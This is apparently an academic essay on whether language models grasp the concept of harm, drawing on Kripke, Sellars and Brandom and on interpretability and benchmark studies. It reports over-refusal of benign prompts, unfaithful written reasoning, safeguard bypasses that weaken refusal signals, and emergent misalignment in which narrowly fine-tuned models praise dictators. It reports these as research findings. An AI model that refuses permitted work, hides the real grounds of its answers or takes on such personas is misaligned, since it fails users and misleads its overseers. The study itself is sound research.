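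Small changes in training material can greatly affect how consistently a model applies a norm. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives an example using the Python question. The model refused to explain how to kill the process when the sample answers in its prompt included a flat statement of refusal, but it explained how when they gave only the reason for refusing, even though the harmfulness of killing a Python process was the same in both cases.

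Biology research gives a harder test because harmless and worrying requests use much the same words. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. The prompts in each set share a task but have different targets: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under special controls. Across 19 models, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. On a small subset, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts.

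A high refusal rate can hide poor discrimination, so the researchers also used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses 90% of both the high-risk and the benign prompts scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and one that refuses 80% of the high-risk prompts and 5% of the benign ones scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. However, Weidener and colleagues assign prompts to risk levels using official lists of organisms and toxins. One of their high-risk prompts is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could equally be the start of an antidote. A model could score a perfect 1 by memorising the lists, so the test's standard is a proxy for harm.

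Refusals are also imperfect evidence of a model's verdict. A pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription doesn't necessarily think the customer intends harm. And some refusals may not come from the model. Weidener and colleagues found the same reason code on 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models, and think that the service around the models explains this better than their weights do. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The order of two options can't make a choice harmful, so something other than harm triggered the refusals. They may have come from a safety filter, and no reason was given for them.

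The inference from matching to sensitivity is therefore an ordinary empirical one. It gets stronger as the cases become more varied and as researchers rule out particular proxies. For current models, it is reasonable for everyday requests but weak in areas such as biology.

### What makes a verdict a mistake

Even if a model passes all of these tests, it might be behaving regularly without following a norm about harm. This doubt goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form.

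Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" to mean *quus*, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5. She can't prove she meant addition by citing a rule she gave herself, such as "count the two heaps together", because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way.

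Kripke has two objections to the obvious reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, whereas addition covers all numbers. Second, her dispositions include errors, so they show what she will say rather than what she *ought* to say, which the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine. If she tends to forget to carry, the function that fits her dispositions exactly is one on which her wrong sums are right.

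The same problem is especially clear for a language model, because its weights and sampling settings determine how it responds to every input that fits within its limits. We can call whatever the model classifies as harmful *harmful-M*. Llama 2's verdict on the can of coke was wrong about harm but correct about harmful-M. If the model's dispositions set its standard, it can never be wrong. Testing it on more cases doesn't help, because every further verdict also fits harmful-M.

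Counting only the verdicts that the model gives in good conditions, without misleading words or distracting instructions, already assumes that the model's verdicts track harm and not harmful-M, because deciding which conditions are good requires that assumption. Kripke argues that whether an adding machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to compute, so the standard comes from the designer. The same may be true of a language model, in which case its developers would be using it to follow a norm against harm.

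Wilfrid Sellars described a kind of behaviour between accidental regularity and deliberate rule-following, which he called *pattern-governed*. When a bee returns to the hive, its dance shows other bees where to find nectar. The bee doesn't have the pattern in mind, but the pattern still explains the dance, because bees that danced this way helped their colonies to survive. In *rule-obeying* behaviour, someone has the rule in mind and acts to satisfy it. Sellars needed pattern-governed behaviour to explain how anyone learns a first language. If all speech were rule-obeying, a child would have to understand the rules before she understood any words. Instead, adults who know the rules train her until her speech fits them.

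Training on ratings looks very much like what Sellars calls pattern-governed behaviour. The model gives its answers partly because people favoured answers that fitted a norm, so the fit isn't luck. Sellars's distinction also supports the view that concepts don't require statable principles, since it implies that much competent speech comes before any grasp of the rules. But a model that got its ratings by responding to alarming words would be just as pattern-governed.

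Brandom's parrot calls out "red" at red things but draws no conclusions from their being red. It may be responding to redness itself and not to a proxy, so if Brandom is right that it still lacks the concept, reliable sensitivity isn't enough for having one, even when it guides behavior. Delphi resembles the parrot because it returned a verdict and drew no further conclusions from it. Current models are much less like the parrot. They will also say that the relative who stole the child's savings should repay the money, and they can use that conclusion to plan what to do next.

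### Correction, and the same gap in people

The sceptic's argument against the model applies equally to the nurse. Her past verdicts are finite in number, her dispositions include errors, and one could define *harmful-N* to fit them all. Few people would conclude that she doesn't grasp the concept of harm. If the argument doesn't count against her, it can't by itself count against the model. Someone who wants to treat them differently has to find a further difference between them.

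The most likely source of a standard for whether someone is following a norm is their relations to other people. Kripke's answer to the sceptic, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that we say someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours often enough for us to accept her as one of us, and we correct her when they don't. A community can treat a model similarly. After members of the public exposed embarrassing errors in Delphi, its makers collected queries it had got wrong, gathered people's judgments about them, and trained an improved version. The rate at which it failed to affirm human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. By this standard, the earlier verdicts count as mistakes because people treated them as mistakes and changed the system.

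Letting the community supply the standard has two problems. The first is that communities are sometimes wrong. If agreement alone determined what counts as harm, the secret theft would become harmless in a society where everybody approved of it. It seems better to say that a community's practice determines which concept the word "harm" expresses, and that facts about the child determine whether the theft harmed her. The second problem is that Delphi took no part in its own correction, whereas the nurse can accept a colleague's criticism, dispute it, or criticise him in turn.

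Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks this second difference is decisive. On his view, which draws on Brandom, people decide whether a model's output is correct, answer for it, and determine how much weight it has. The model undertakes no commitments, and making it more capable doesn't change that. He adds that no behavioural test could show otherwise, because having a place in a practice isn't a kind of behaviour. He leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems such a place.

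This is a plausible account of who is responsible for what a model writes, but a less convincing account of what grasping a concept involves. The student is fully answerable for his claims about harm, yet he still judges harm by tears. Since someone can be answerable without grasping the concept, it is worth asking whether a system could grasp it without being answerable. Brandom's followers would say no, because they think a verdict can be correct only where people hold one another to it. But people already hold the model's verdicts to the standard for harm. Whether those verdicts depend on the same things as the standard is a separate question, which experiments can help answer.

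Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current AI systems reason very competently in many areas, including morality, but don't think they have the two "moral powers" that John Rawls described. One is the ability to have a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. For Rawls, a sense of justice involves acting *from* principles and not merely in line with them, and it has to last. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that people exercise these powers over a whole life, and they doubt that better models will acquire them without deliberate design. Grasping a concept requires less. If the nurse stopped caring about justice tomorrow, she could still tell that the theft harmed the child.

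## What models can say about the rules they apply

A model that judges cases well may not be able to say how it decides them. Researchers can't check a model's explanation of how it judges harm, because philosophers haven't agreed on a definition and researchers don't know which rule the model uses. They have therefore mostly studied simpler concepts, often with rules they made up, so that they can check both the model's verdicts and the rule it states against a known rule.

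### Applying a rule without stating it

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models five-word strings, each labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". Their test, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule. The models had to label new strings and then state the rule, either by choosing between two descriptions or in their own words.

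Ordinary strings often fit several rules at once. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", you need a string containing "DOG" to tell whether capitals matter. So the researchers also altered strings in 15 ways, for example by misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym, and checked whether a model still labelled them correctly.

With labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled strings well but was bad at explaining the rule. On the three kinds of rule it handled best, it labelled 99% of ordinary strings and 90% of altered ones correctly, but stated the rule in its own words only 7% of the time. GPT-4 scored 100% and 93% on the labels and stated the rule 72% of the time. But the examples were still in the prompt when GPT-4 stated the rule, so it may have worked the rule out from them, without access to what produced its labels. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a correct statement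 isn't enough to show that a model is describing its own process.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of labelled strings. For ten kinds of rule, it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly but could not state any of the rules. After training on correct explanations of the other rules, it could sometimes state the rule for only three of the ten kinds, with a success rate of at most 40%. It often identified the right word but misstated the rule. For strings that had to end with "sharp", it wrote that the input contained "sharp" and a noun. The researchers read hundreds of such statements to see whether any described a different rule that fitted the model's labels equally well, and found none.

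In an appendix, Sherburn and colleagues suggest that the failure may have occurred because fine-tuning simply added a *linear classifier*, a weighted sum that turns the network's final activations into a label. The rule would then be isolated, like the food aversion of Evans's rat. It would exist only in the last step, which produces "True" or "False", and the model could not use it to compose an explanation.

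They didn't test this idea, and GPT-3 may instead have just been poor at writing explanations. It was already bad at stating rules before the fine-tuning, and it had not been trained to follow instructions. Most of the work dates from before July 2023, so the scores are no guide to current models. But they show that a network can apply a rule almost perfectly, even on altered cases, and still fail to state it.

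### Learning from examples and then stating the rule

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, got a very different result from similar training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". One distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, puts the place somewhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows it to two points, and a third usually settles it. City 50337 was Paris, but this was not stated in any training example, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away.

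The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. Across five hidden cities, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They could also use what they had learned, for example to pick out a food that people eat in the city. In another task, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of functions could write definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones.

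GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when trained on them. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned the answer during training rather than working it out when asked, so the result is better evidence about learned rules than GPT-4's success on ArticulateRules.

Names may have helped, since "City 50337" gave the models something to attach the distances to. In a task without names, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a random mixture of two functions and asked which two they were. The models beat the baseline but did poorly. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests from examples that never used the word "harm" might be in a similar position. The models also had the advantage of already knowing about Paris and about adding 14, so they only had to find which familiar description fitted, whereas no familiar description of harm fits all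 the cases.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as taking or avoiding risks. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although the prompt contained no hint of the trained behaviour. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) built on this experiment in *Self-Interpretability* to find out whether models could report a learned rule in more detail.

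Plunkett and colleagues invented tastes for 100 characters, each of whom always faced one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five features, including floor area and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth took the condo with the higher total:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The x's are the condo's features on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −60 and ceiling height a weight of 20, weights that common sense about condos would not help anyone guess. Suppose also that two condos differ only in these features. The first rates 0.9 for area and 0.5 for ceilings, so they add −54 + 10 = −44 to its score. The second rates 0.4 and 0.3, which adds −24 + 6 = −18, so Macbeth chooses the second condo, even though it is smaller and has lower ceilings.

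Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, in examples that never mentioned the weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights each model was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' statements correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. GPT-4o's stated weights account for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the estimated ones, so the reports are informative but rough.

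Models also got better at this with training. After the researchers trained them on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest recorded for people in comparable tasks is about 0.80. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose tastes had played no part in the fine-tuning, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. I would rely less on that last result, because those tastes weren't random. A model's general idea of Jean Valjean could shape both the cereal it chooses for him and what it says he cares about, even if the model knows nothing about how it chooses.

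Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given a model two separate dispositions, one to choose as he does and one to describe him correctly. The description would then be true but play no part in the model's choices.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of a closer connection. The researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. Plunkett and colleagues point out, however, that a model could do this by working out its response and then reporting some feature of it. The nurse could also predict her verdict on a new case by imagining the case, without learning anything about why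 she would reach it.

### Stating a definition without applying it

Examiners ask for definitions because a person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues build their test on this assumption. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly and then misapplies the concept, they call its apparent understanding a *potemkin*, after the fake villages of legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to follow it when asked to write in it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

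"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). They then had to classify examples, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these further questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers double the share for those questions. Suppose a model defines "slant rhyme" correctly and then misclassifies 20 out of 100 pairs of words. Its potemkin rate is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40.

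The average rate across the models was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classifying rate is doubled, so 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The writing and editing rates are simply the shares of wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate for writing, 0.23, and Qwen2-VL the highest, 0.62.

A model might misapply a concept because it consistently misunderstands it, as the student does with harm, or because its answers conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new conversation which of the two it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1% or 2%. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore look less like the student's consistent misunderstanding.

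A correct definition alone is little evidence of understanding, even from a person. So they also looked only at concepts that a model had both defined correctly and applied correctly to several examples, but its further answers on these were only modestly better. People might also fail the tasks. They respond to this objection with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but testing people would have been a stronger response. Without a human score, it is hard to know how bad 27.5% is, especially for the psychological biases, where experts had labelled posts from a Reddit forum and may not always have agreed.

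People, like models, can recite a definition they can't apply. Most teachers have met a student who can define harm but misjudges a case of theft. A model that does the same isn't failing in a uniquely inhuman way, because being able to define a concept is poor evidence of understanding it.

A second, automated test by Mancoridis and colleagues is less convincing. A model wrote questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its own answers. It was told to make some answers slightly wrong and had to notice the errors when grading. The average score was 0.62, which the researchers call a lower bound on misunderstanding. But a model can also disagree with itself because it made a calculation error or failed to make an answer wrong as instructed. o3-mini scored 0.66, although it had hardly ever contradicted itself on the other test.

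Newer models have a different difficulty with definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. For example, they deleted "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". The five models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were much better at spotting false definitions than at accepting correct ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the correct definitions had probably been in the models' training data and the errors were subtle.

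Some of the rejections may have been fair, because glossaries differ from the standard in how they define a term. Ejaz and colleagues also asked models to judge definitions rather than cases, so they didn't measure whether newer models apply what they can define. Their result still bears on Peacocke's argument. A model's acceptance of a principle was already weak evidence that it has tacit knowledge of it, and rejection may be no better as evidence that it doesn't, since a model that tends to find fault with any definition it reads might reject even the right account of harm.

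### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

Ejaz and colleagues also read the explanations that came with the verdicts. Most of the models looked for faults in correct definitions and sometimes invented them. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often noticed that something was wrong with a definition and accepted it anyway. When a verdict contradicts the stated reasons, something besides those reasons must have helped to produce it. Explicit reasoning also did not reliably make the verdicts more accurate.

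A model's written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, researchers can change a detail in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Suppose a model judges a theft more harmful whenever the description says that the victim cried, but its reasoning mentions only the money she lost. The reasoning might be a good argument about harm, but it would omit a detail that affected the judgment, and a reader who saw only that one case could not tell.

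In their review of this research, Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that the written reasoning of such models does not always reflect the factors behind their answers. They add that these studies usually measure whether a model mentions a factor without being asked, so a model that leaves it out might still be able to report it. They also point out that reasoning that names the right factor may rest on common sense. For example, anyone could guess why a model refused to explain how to poison a neighbour, so a model that gives the correct reason hasn't thereby shown any knowledge of itself.

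Plunkett and colleagues say developers widely consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because the models could learn to write acceptable reasons while acting on others. They suggest instead training models to describe their own decisions accurately, as they did with Macbeth's weights. They hope this would also make the written reasoning more faithful, but haven't yet tested whether it does.

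### Passing a concept from one model to another

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, look at a different limit. They ask how much of a concept one model can pass to another in words, and whether stronger models pass on more. Their method works like this:

1. A model called the transmitter reads a prompt such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of texts yes or no.
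2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and labels but not the prompt. It writes the prompt that it thinks produced them.
3. The transmitter applies the receiver's prompt to new texts.
4. The researchers compare these labels with the ones that the original prompt gives for the same new texts.

The third step matters because a receiver can write a rule that sounds like the original but applies differently. Comparing labels avoids rewarding the receiver merely for using the right vocabulary.

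The researchers score the match by *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one set of labels reveals about the other. If half the texts are labelled yes and half no, a perfect match scores 1 bit and unrelated labels score 0. The score falls quickly as agreement drops. It is about 0.53 bits when the two sets agree on 90% of the yes texts and 90% of the no texts, and about 0.19 when they agree on 75% of each. A rule that got every label backwards would also score 1 bit, so Spangher and colleagues also report a measure of accuracy.

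A concept might fail to get across only because the original prompt was badly written. To guard against this, they built prompts out of small pieces, such as "no filler words" for the concept of concise wording, and kept the pieces that helped. They then estimated how many useful pieces they had missed, with a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species:

estimated total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

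S is the number of different pieces found so far, f₁ the number that turned up exactly once, and f₂ the number that turned up exactly twice. With 40 pieces, of which 12 turned up once and 5 twice, the estimate is 40 + 132/12 = 51, so about 11 are still missing. Estimating how much the missing pieces would add to the score then gives the best score the prompt could reach. This estimate covers only the kinds of pieces the search could find, which leaves out things like tone.

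Spangher and colleagues ran this on 1,270 concepts with 14 models of between 1.2 and 73 billion weights. For each concept they plotted the score against a measure of the models' capability and fitted a curve. Their benchmark was how well the best models passed on rules that a program could check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They sorted the concepts into three groups:

| Group | Concepts | What happened as models got stronger | Typical concepts |
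|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissible | 321 (25%) | The score levelled off at or above the benchmark | Local patterns, such as the set-up and punchline of a joke |
| Still improving | 884 (70%) | The score kept rising | Patterns across a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Capped | 65 (5%) | The score levelled off below the benchmark | Concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as a comic's voice |

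The largest group is the least certain. Its rising scores are fitted with a straight line, which has no upper limit, so the fit can't show that these concepts will ever reach the benchmark. The placement of individual concepts is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of ending up in the same group.

### Whether the models lack the tacit knowledge

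Spangher and colleagues infer from the capped concepts that language models don't have the tacit knowledge needed to interpret them together. They ruled out several simpler explanations. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help, and all 65 concepts stayed below the benchmark even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models. Adding two positive and two negative examples to the transmitter's prompt clearly improved four concepts with both of the models they compared, about as many as they would expect by chance.

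A model may fail to pass on a concept in words and still have it. Suppose a nurse sorted a hundred cases of harm and a colleague tried to write down her rule from the results. If his rule failed on the next hundred cases, nobody would conclude that she didn't know what harm was. One would expect this method to lose tacit knowledge, because it keeps only what can be written as a rule.

Spangher and colleagues saw this problem and let the receiver put examples in the prompt it wrote, but that made recovery worse. Oddly, in the same test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model without examples recovered more on the capped concepts, which were supposed to be the hardest, than on all concepts together (0.076 bits versus 0.043). This may be noise, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the models have nothing to pass on.

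The models' labels are more informative. Each model labelled texts for the capped concepts as reliably as for the others, so it was applying something stable, but the largest models agreed with one another least on these concepts. Each may have settled on its own proxy for a comic's voice, in which case they do lack the shared understanding that Spangher and colleagues have in mind. Or some of them may have it and others not. Human judgments of the same texts would help to decide between these possibilities, but the method deliberately uses none. Without them, a high score doesn't prove understanding either, because a transmitter that labelled texts by their length would be easy to copy.

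The comparison with people has a similar gap. For 37 of the 65 capped concepts, Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of how far people agree, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of them (76%). Trained annotators mostly agree, for instance, on who a dark joke targets. But those people were labelling other material, such as memes and television scenes, and nobody asked them to work out one another's rules and write them down. People might do that as badly as the models, given how few could explain why they judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect.

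Conversely, two models can evidently pass a rule back and forth even when people agree little about the concept. Of the transmissible and still-improving concepts for which earlier studies existed, people agreed poorly on 53%, including how much laughter a joke will get.

All 1,270 concepts came from writing and professional work, such as humour, patents, peer review and code review. The capped ones came only from humour, peer review, news homepages and creative writing. Spangher and colleagues don't know whether factual or procedural concepts would behave the same way. Harm is partly factual, since it depends on what happens to a person, but people also disagree about it for reasons that more facts wouldn't settle. Harm could plausibly fall into any of the three groups.

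## How harm is represented inside language models

The rule in a model's explanation may play no part in producing its verdicts, so researchers also look in its activations for what does. They treat a layer's activations for a given token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ. Such a direction may be the model's representation of harm.

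### Finding a direction

The simplest method takes the average activations for harmful inputs and subtracts the average for harmless ones:

direction = mean activation on harmful inputs − mean activation on harmless inputs

Suppose a network has only two activations. Two harmful requests produce (5, 2) and (7, 4), with a mean of (6, 3). Two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The direction from the harmless mean to the harmful mean is (6, 3) − (2, 2) = (4, 1). A researcher can classify a new request by checking which mean it is closer to. She can also steer the network by adding the direction to its activations, then see whether its answer changes. For the first harmless request, this moves the activations from (1, 3) to (5, 4), which is closer to the harmful mean.

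As with Othello-GPT, changing the model's answer by adding a direction to its activations is stronger evidence than classifying the request from those activations, because a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses. If adding the direction changes the output as predicted, the direction is at least connected to something that produces output.

Steering can also mislead, because it can push a model into states it never normally reaches. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers forced Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not how much it contributes to ordinary answers.

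### Harmfulness and refusal

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups might only represent refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens between them mark the end of the user's turn. Without those tokens, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%, and the other two models also refused fewer. The refusal therefore seems to form partly after the request has ended.

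The most useful cases were the models' mistakes: harmful requests they had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt.

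On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. The two directions had little in common. On Llama 2, their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged about 0.1.

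Since both directions could cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would lead to opposite answers. After each request they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The normal answer for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, is "No". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change this to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model decline should leave it at "No".

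The results matched these predictions. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction turned "Certainly" into "No", and subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction pushed the models towards refusing in one task and towards "Certainly" in the other, so a general tendency to say no can't explain the results. The models seem to have a state that affects both how they respond to a request and how they answer a question about it. That makes it less isolated than the rat's aversion to a food that once made it sick, but the nurse uses what she knows about harm in far more than two ways. Zhao and colleagues also found that some ways of bypassing a model's safeguards weaken the refusal signal but leave much of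 the harmfulness signal in place.

The researchers call the harmfulness signal the model's internal "belief", and tested how well it classified requests that the models had handled wrongly. It correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. Those requests came from XSTest, where alarming words often trigger mistaken refusals, so the signal can't depend on such words alone. Of the harmful requests that the models had accepted, it correctly classified 93.9% on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. A model that accepts a harmful request therefore doesn't always represent it internally as harmful.

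The harmfulness directions also varied more between types of risk than the refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent harm in fine detail. The variation would also fit Bradley's suspicion that the word "harm" covers several notions.

### Harm among other moral categories

Two studies from 2026 use Moral Foundations Theory to examine harm alongside other moral concerns. The theory divides these concerns into care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation, and some versions add liberty/oppression.

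*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. For each of the six categories, a linear classifier learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. The classifier's weights gave a direction for the category.

The direction for care/harm is distinct from those for the other five moral categories but shares something with each of them. In the main model, which has 1.5 billion weights, its cosine similarity at a middle layer was 0.26 with fairness, 0.25 with loyalty, 0.23 with sanctity, 0.22 with liberty and 0.19 with authority. These values would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it treated the categories as unrelated. The average over all pairs of categories was 0.26, so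 care/harm doesn't appear to be the hub that connects them.

The method might have created this overlap, since any distinctive text differs from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson checked by building six non-moral directions in the same way, for concepts such as tense, sentiment and grammatical correctness. Their average similarity was only 0.013. Non-moral directions built against one shared set of neutral sentences had an average similarity of 0.53, so the matching of sentences mattered a great deal. Emotion could still explain the overlap, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners, and only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, had much to do with feeling. Reblitz-Richardson says the comparison needed to rule this out has not been run.

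*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that such directions affect output. The researchers steered 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, along a direction for each of the five original categories and had each model fill in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. But the questionnaire measures how much importance a respondent gives to concerns such as care, which can increase without the respondent getting any better at recognising harm.

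Yu and colleagues think that separate directions count against the theory that moral judgment is always about perceived harm. That conclusion seems too strong. They found some of their directions by contrasting one moral category with the others, which subtracts whatever the categories share, including any common element of perceived harm. Reblitz-Richardson found that the categories do share something, though nobody has established whether it is harm, emotion or something else.

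In one Llama model, Yu and colleagues also split the care direction into narrower features, including one group for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Neither group would respond to the secret theft of the child's savings, though the model may have other features that would.

Both studies found the categories in models that had not been trained to refuse requests or follow norms. In the smallest OLMo model, the six directions were almost unrelated before training, with an average similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.31 within 2,000 training steps. Training a model to predict what people write therefore seems to be enough to give it organised states that correspond to moral concerns, including care and harm. Like the findings about Othello-GPT, this weakens the argument that a pure text predictor can represent only words.

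Moral dilemmas can test whether a model combines its moral categories. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. If the model represented such cases as a mixture of the two concerns, the direction for care-against-authority dilemmas would lie in the plane containing the care and authority directions. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, measured by squared length, lay in the plane of its own two categories, compared with about 4% for planes of unrelated categories. The two relevant categories contributed about equally.

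Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension itself and not a verdict about it. The 12% supports the modest claim that the model registers which concerns are involved. The remaining 88% is poor evidence that the model represents tension, because the dilemmas were brief stories and the single-category sentences were plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this difference in style may account for most of the 88%.

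### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

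Bad coding habits and admiration for dictators change together when a model is trained on one of them. This suggests a shared mechanism, because training on one should not produce the other if the model stored them separately. Davies's requirement of causal systematicity calls for this kind of evidence.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and bad recommendations about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 *attention heads*, the units that make up a model's attention layers, by how far each moved the activations towards misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

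Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for the finance copy, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing randomly chosen heads had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, and the smaller drop for medicine shows that five heads are not the whole mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that the direction they traced may partly reflect the content or style of the answers.

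Nadaf found that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model already represented the difference between reckless and cautious speakers before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since only the description changed, any difference in the activations had to come from it. These differences overlapped heavily across four fields, including code and sports.

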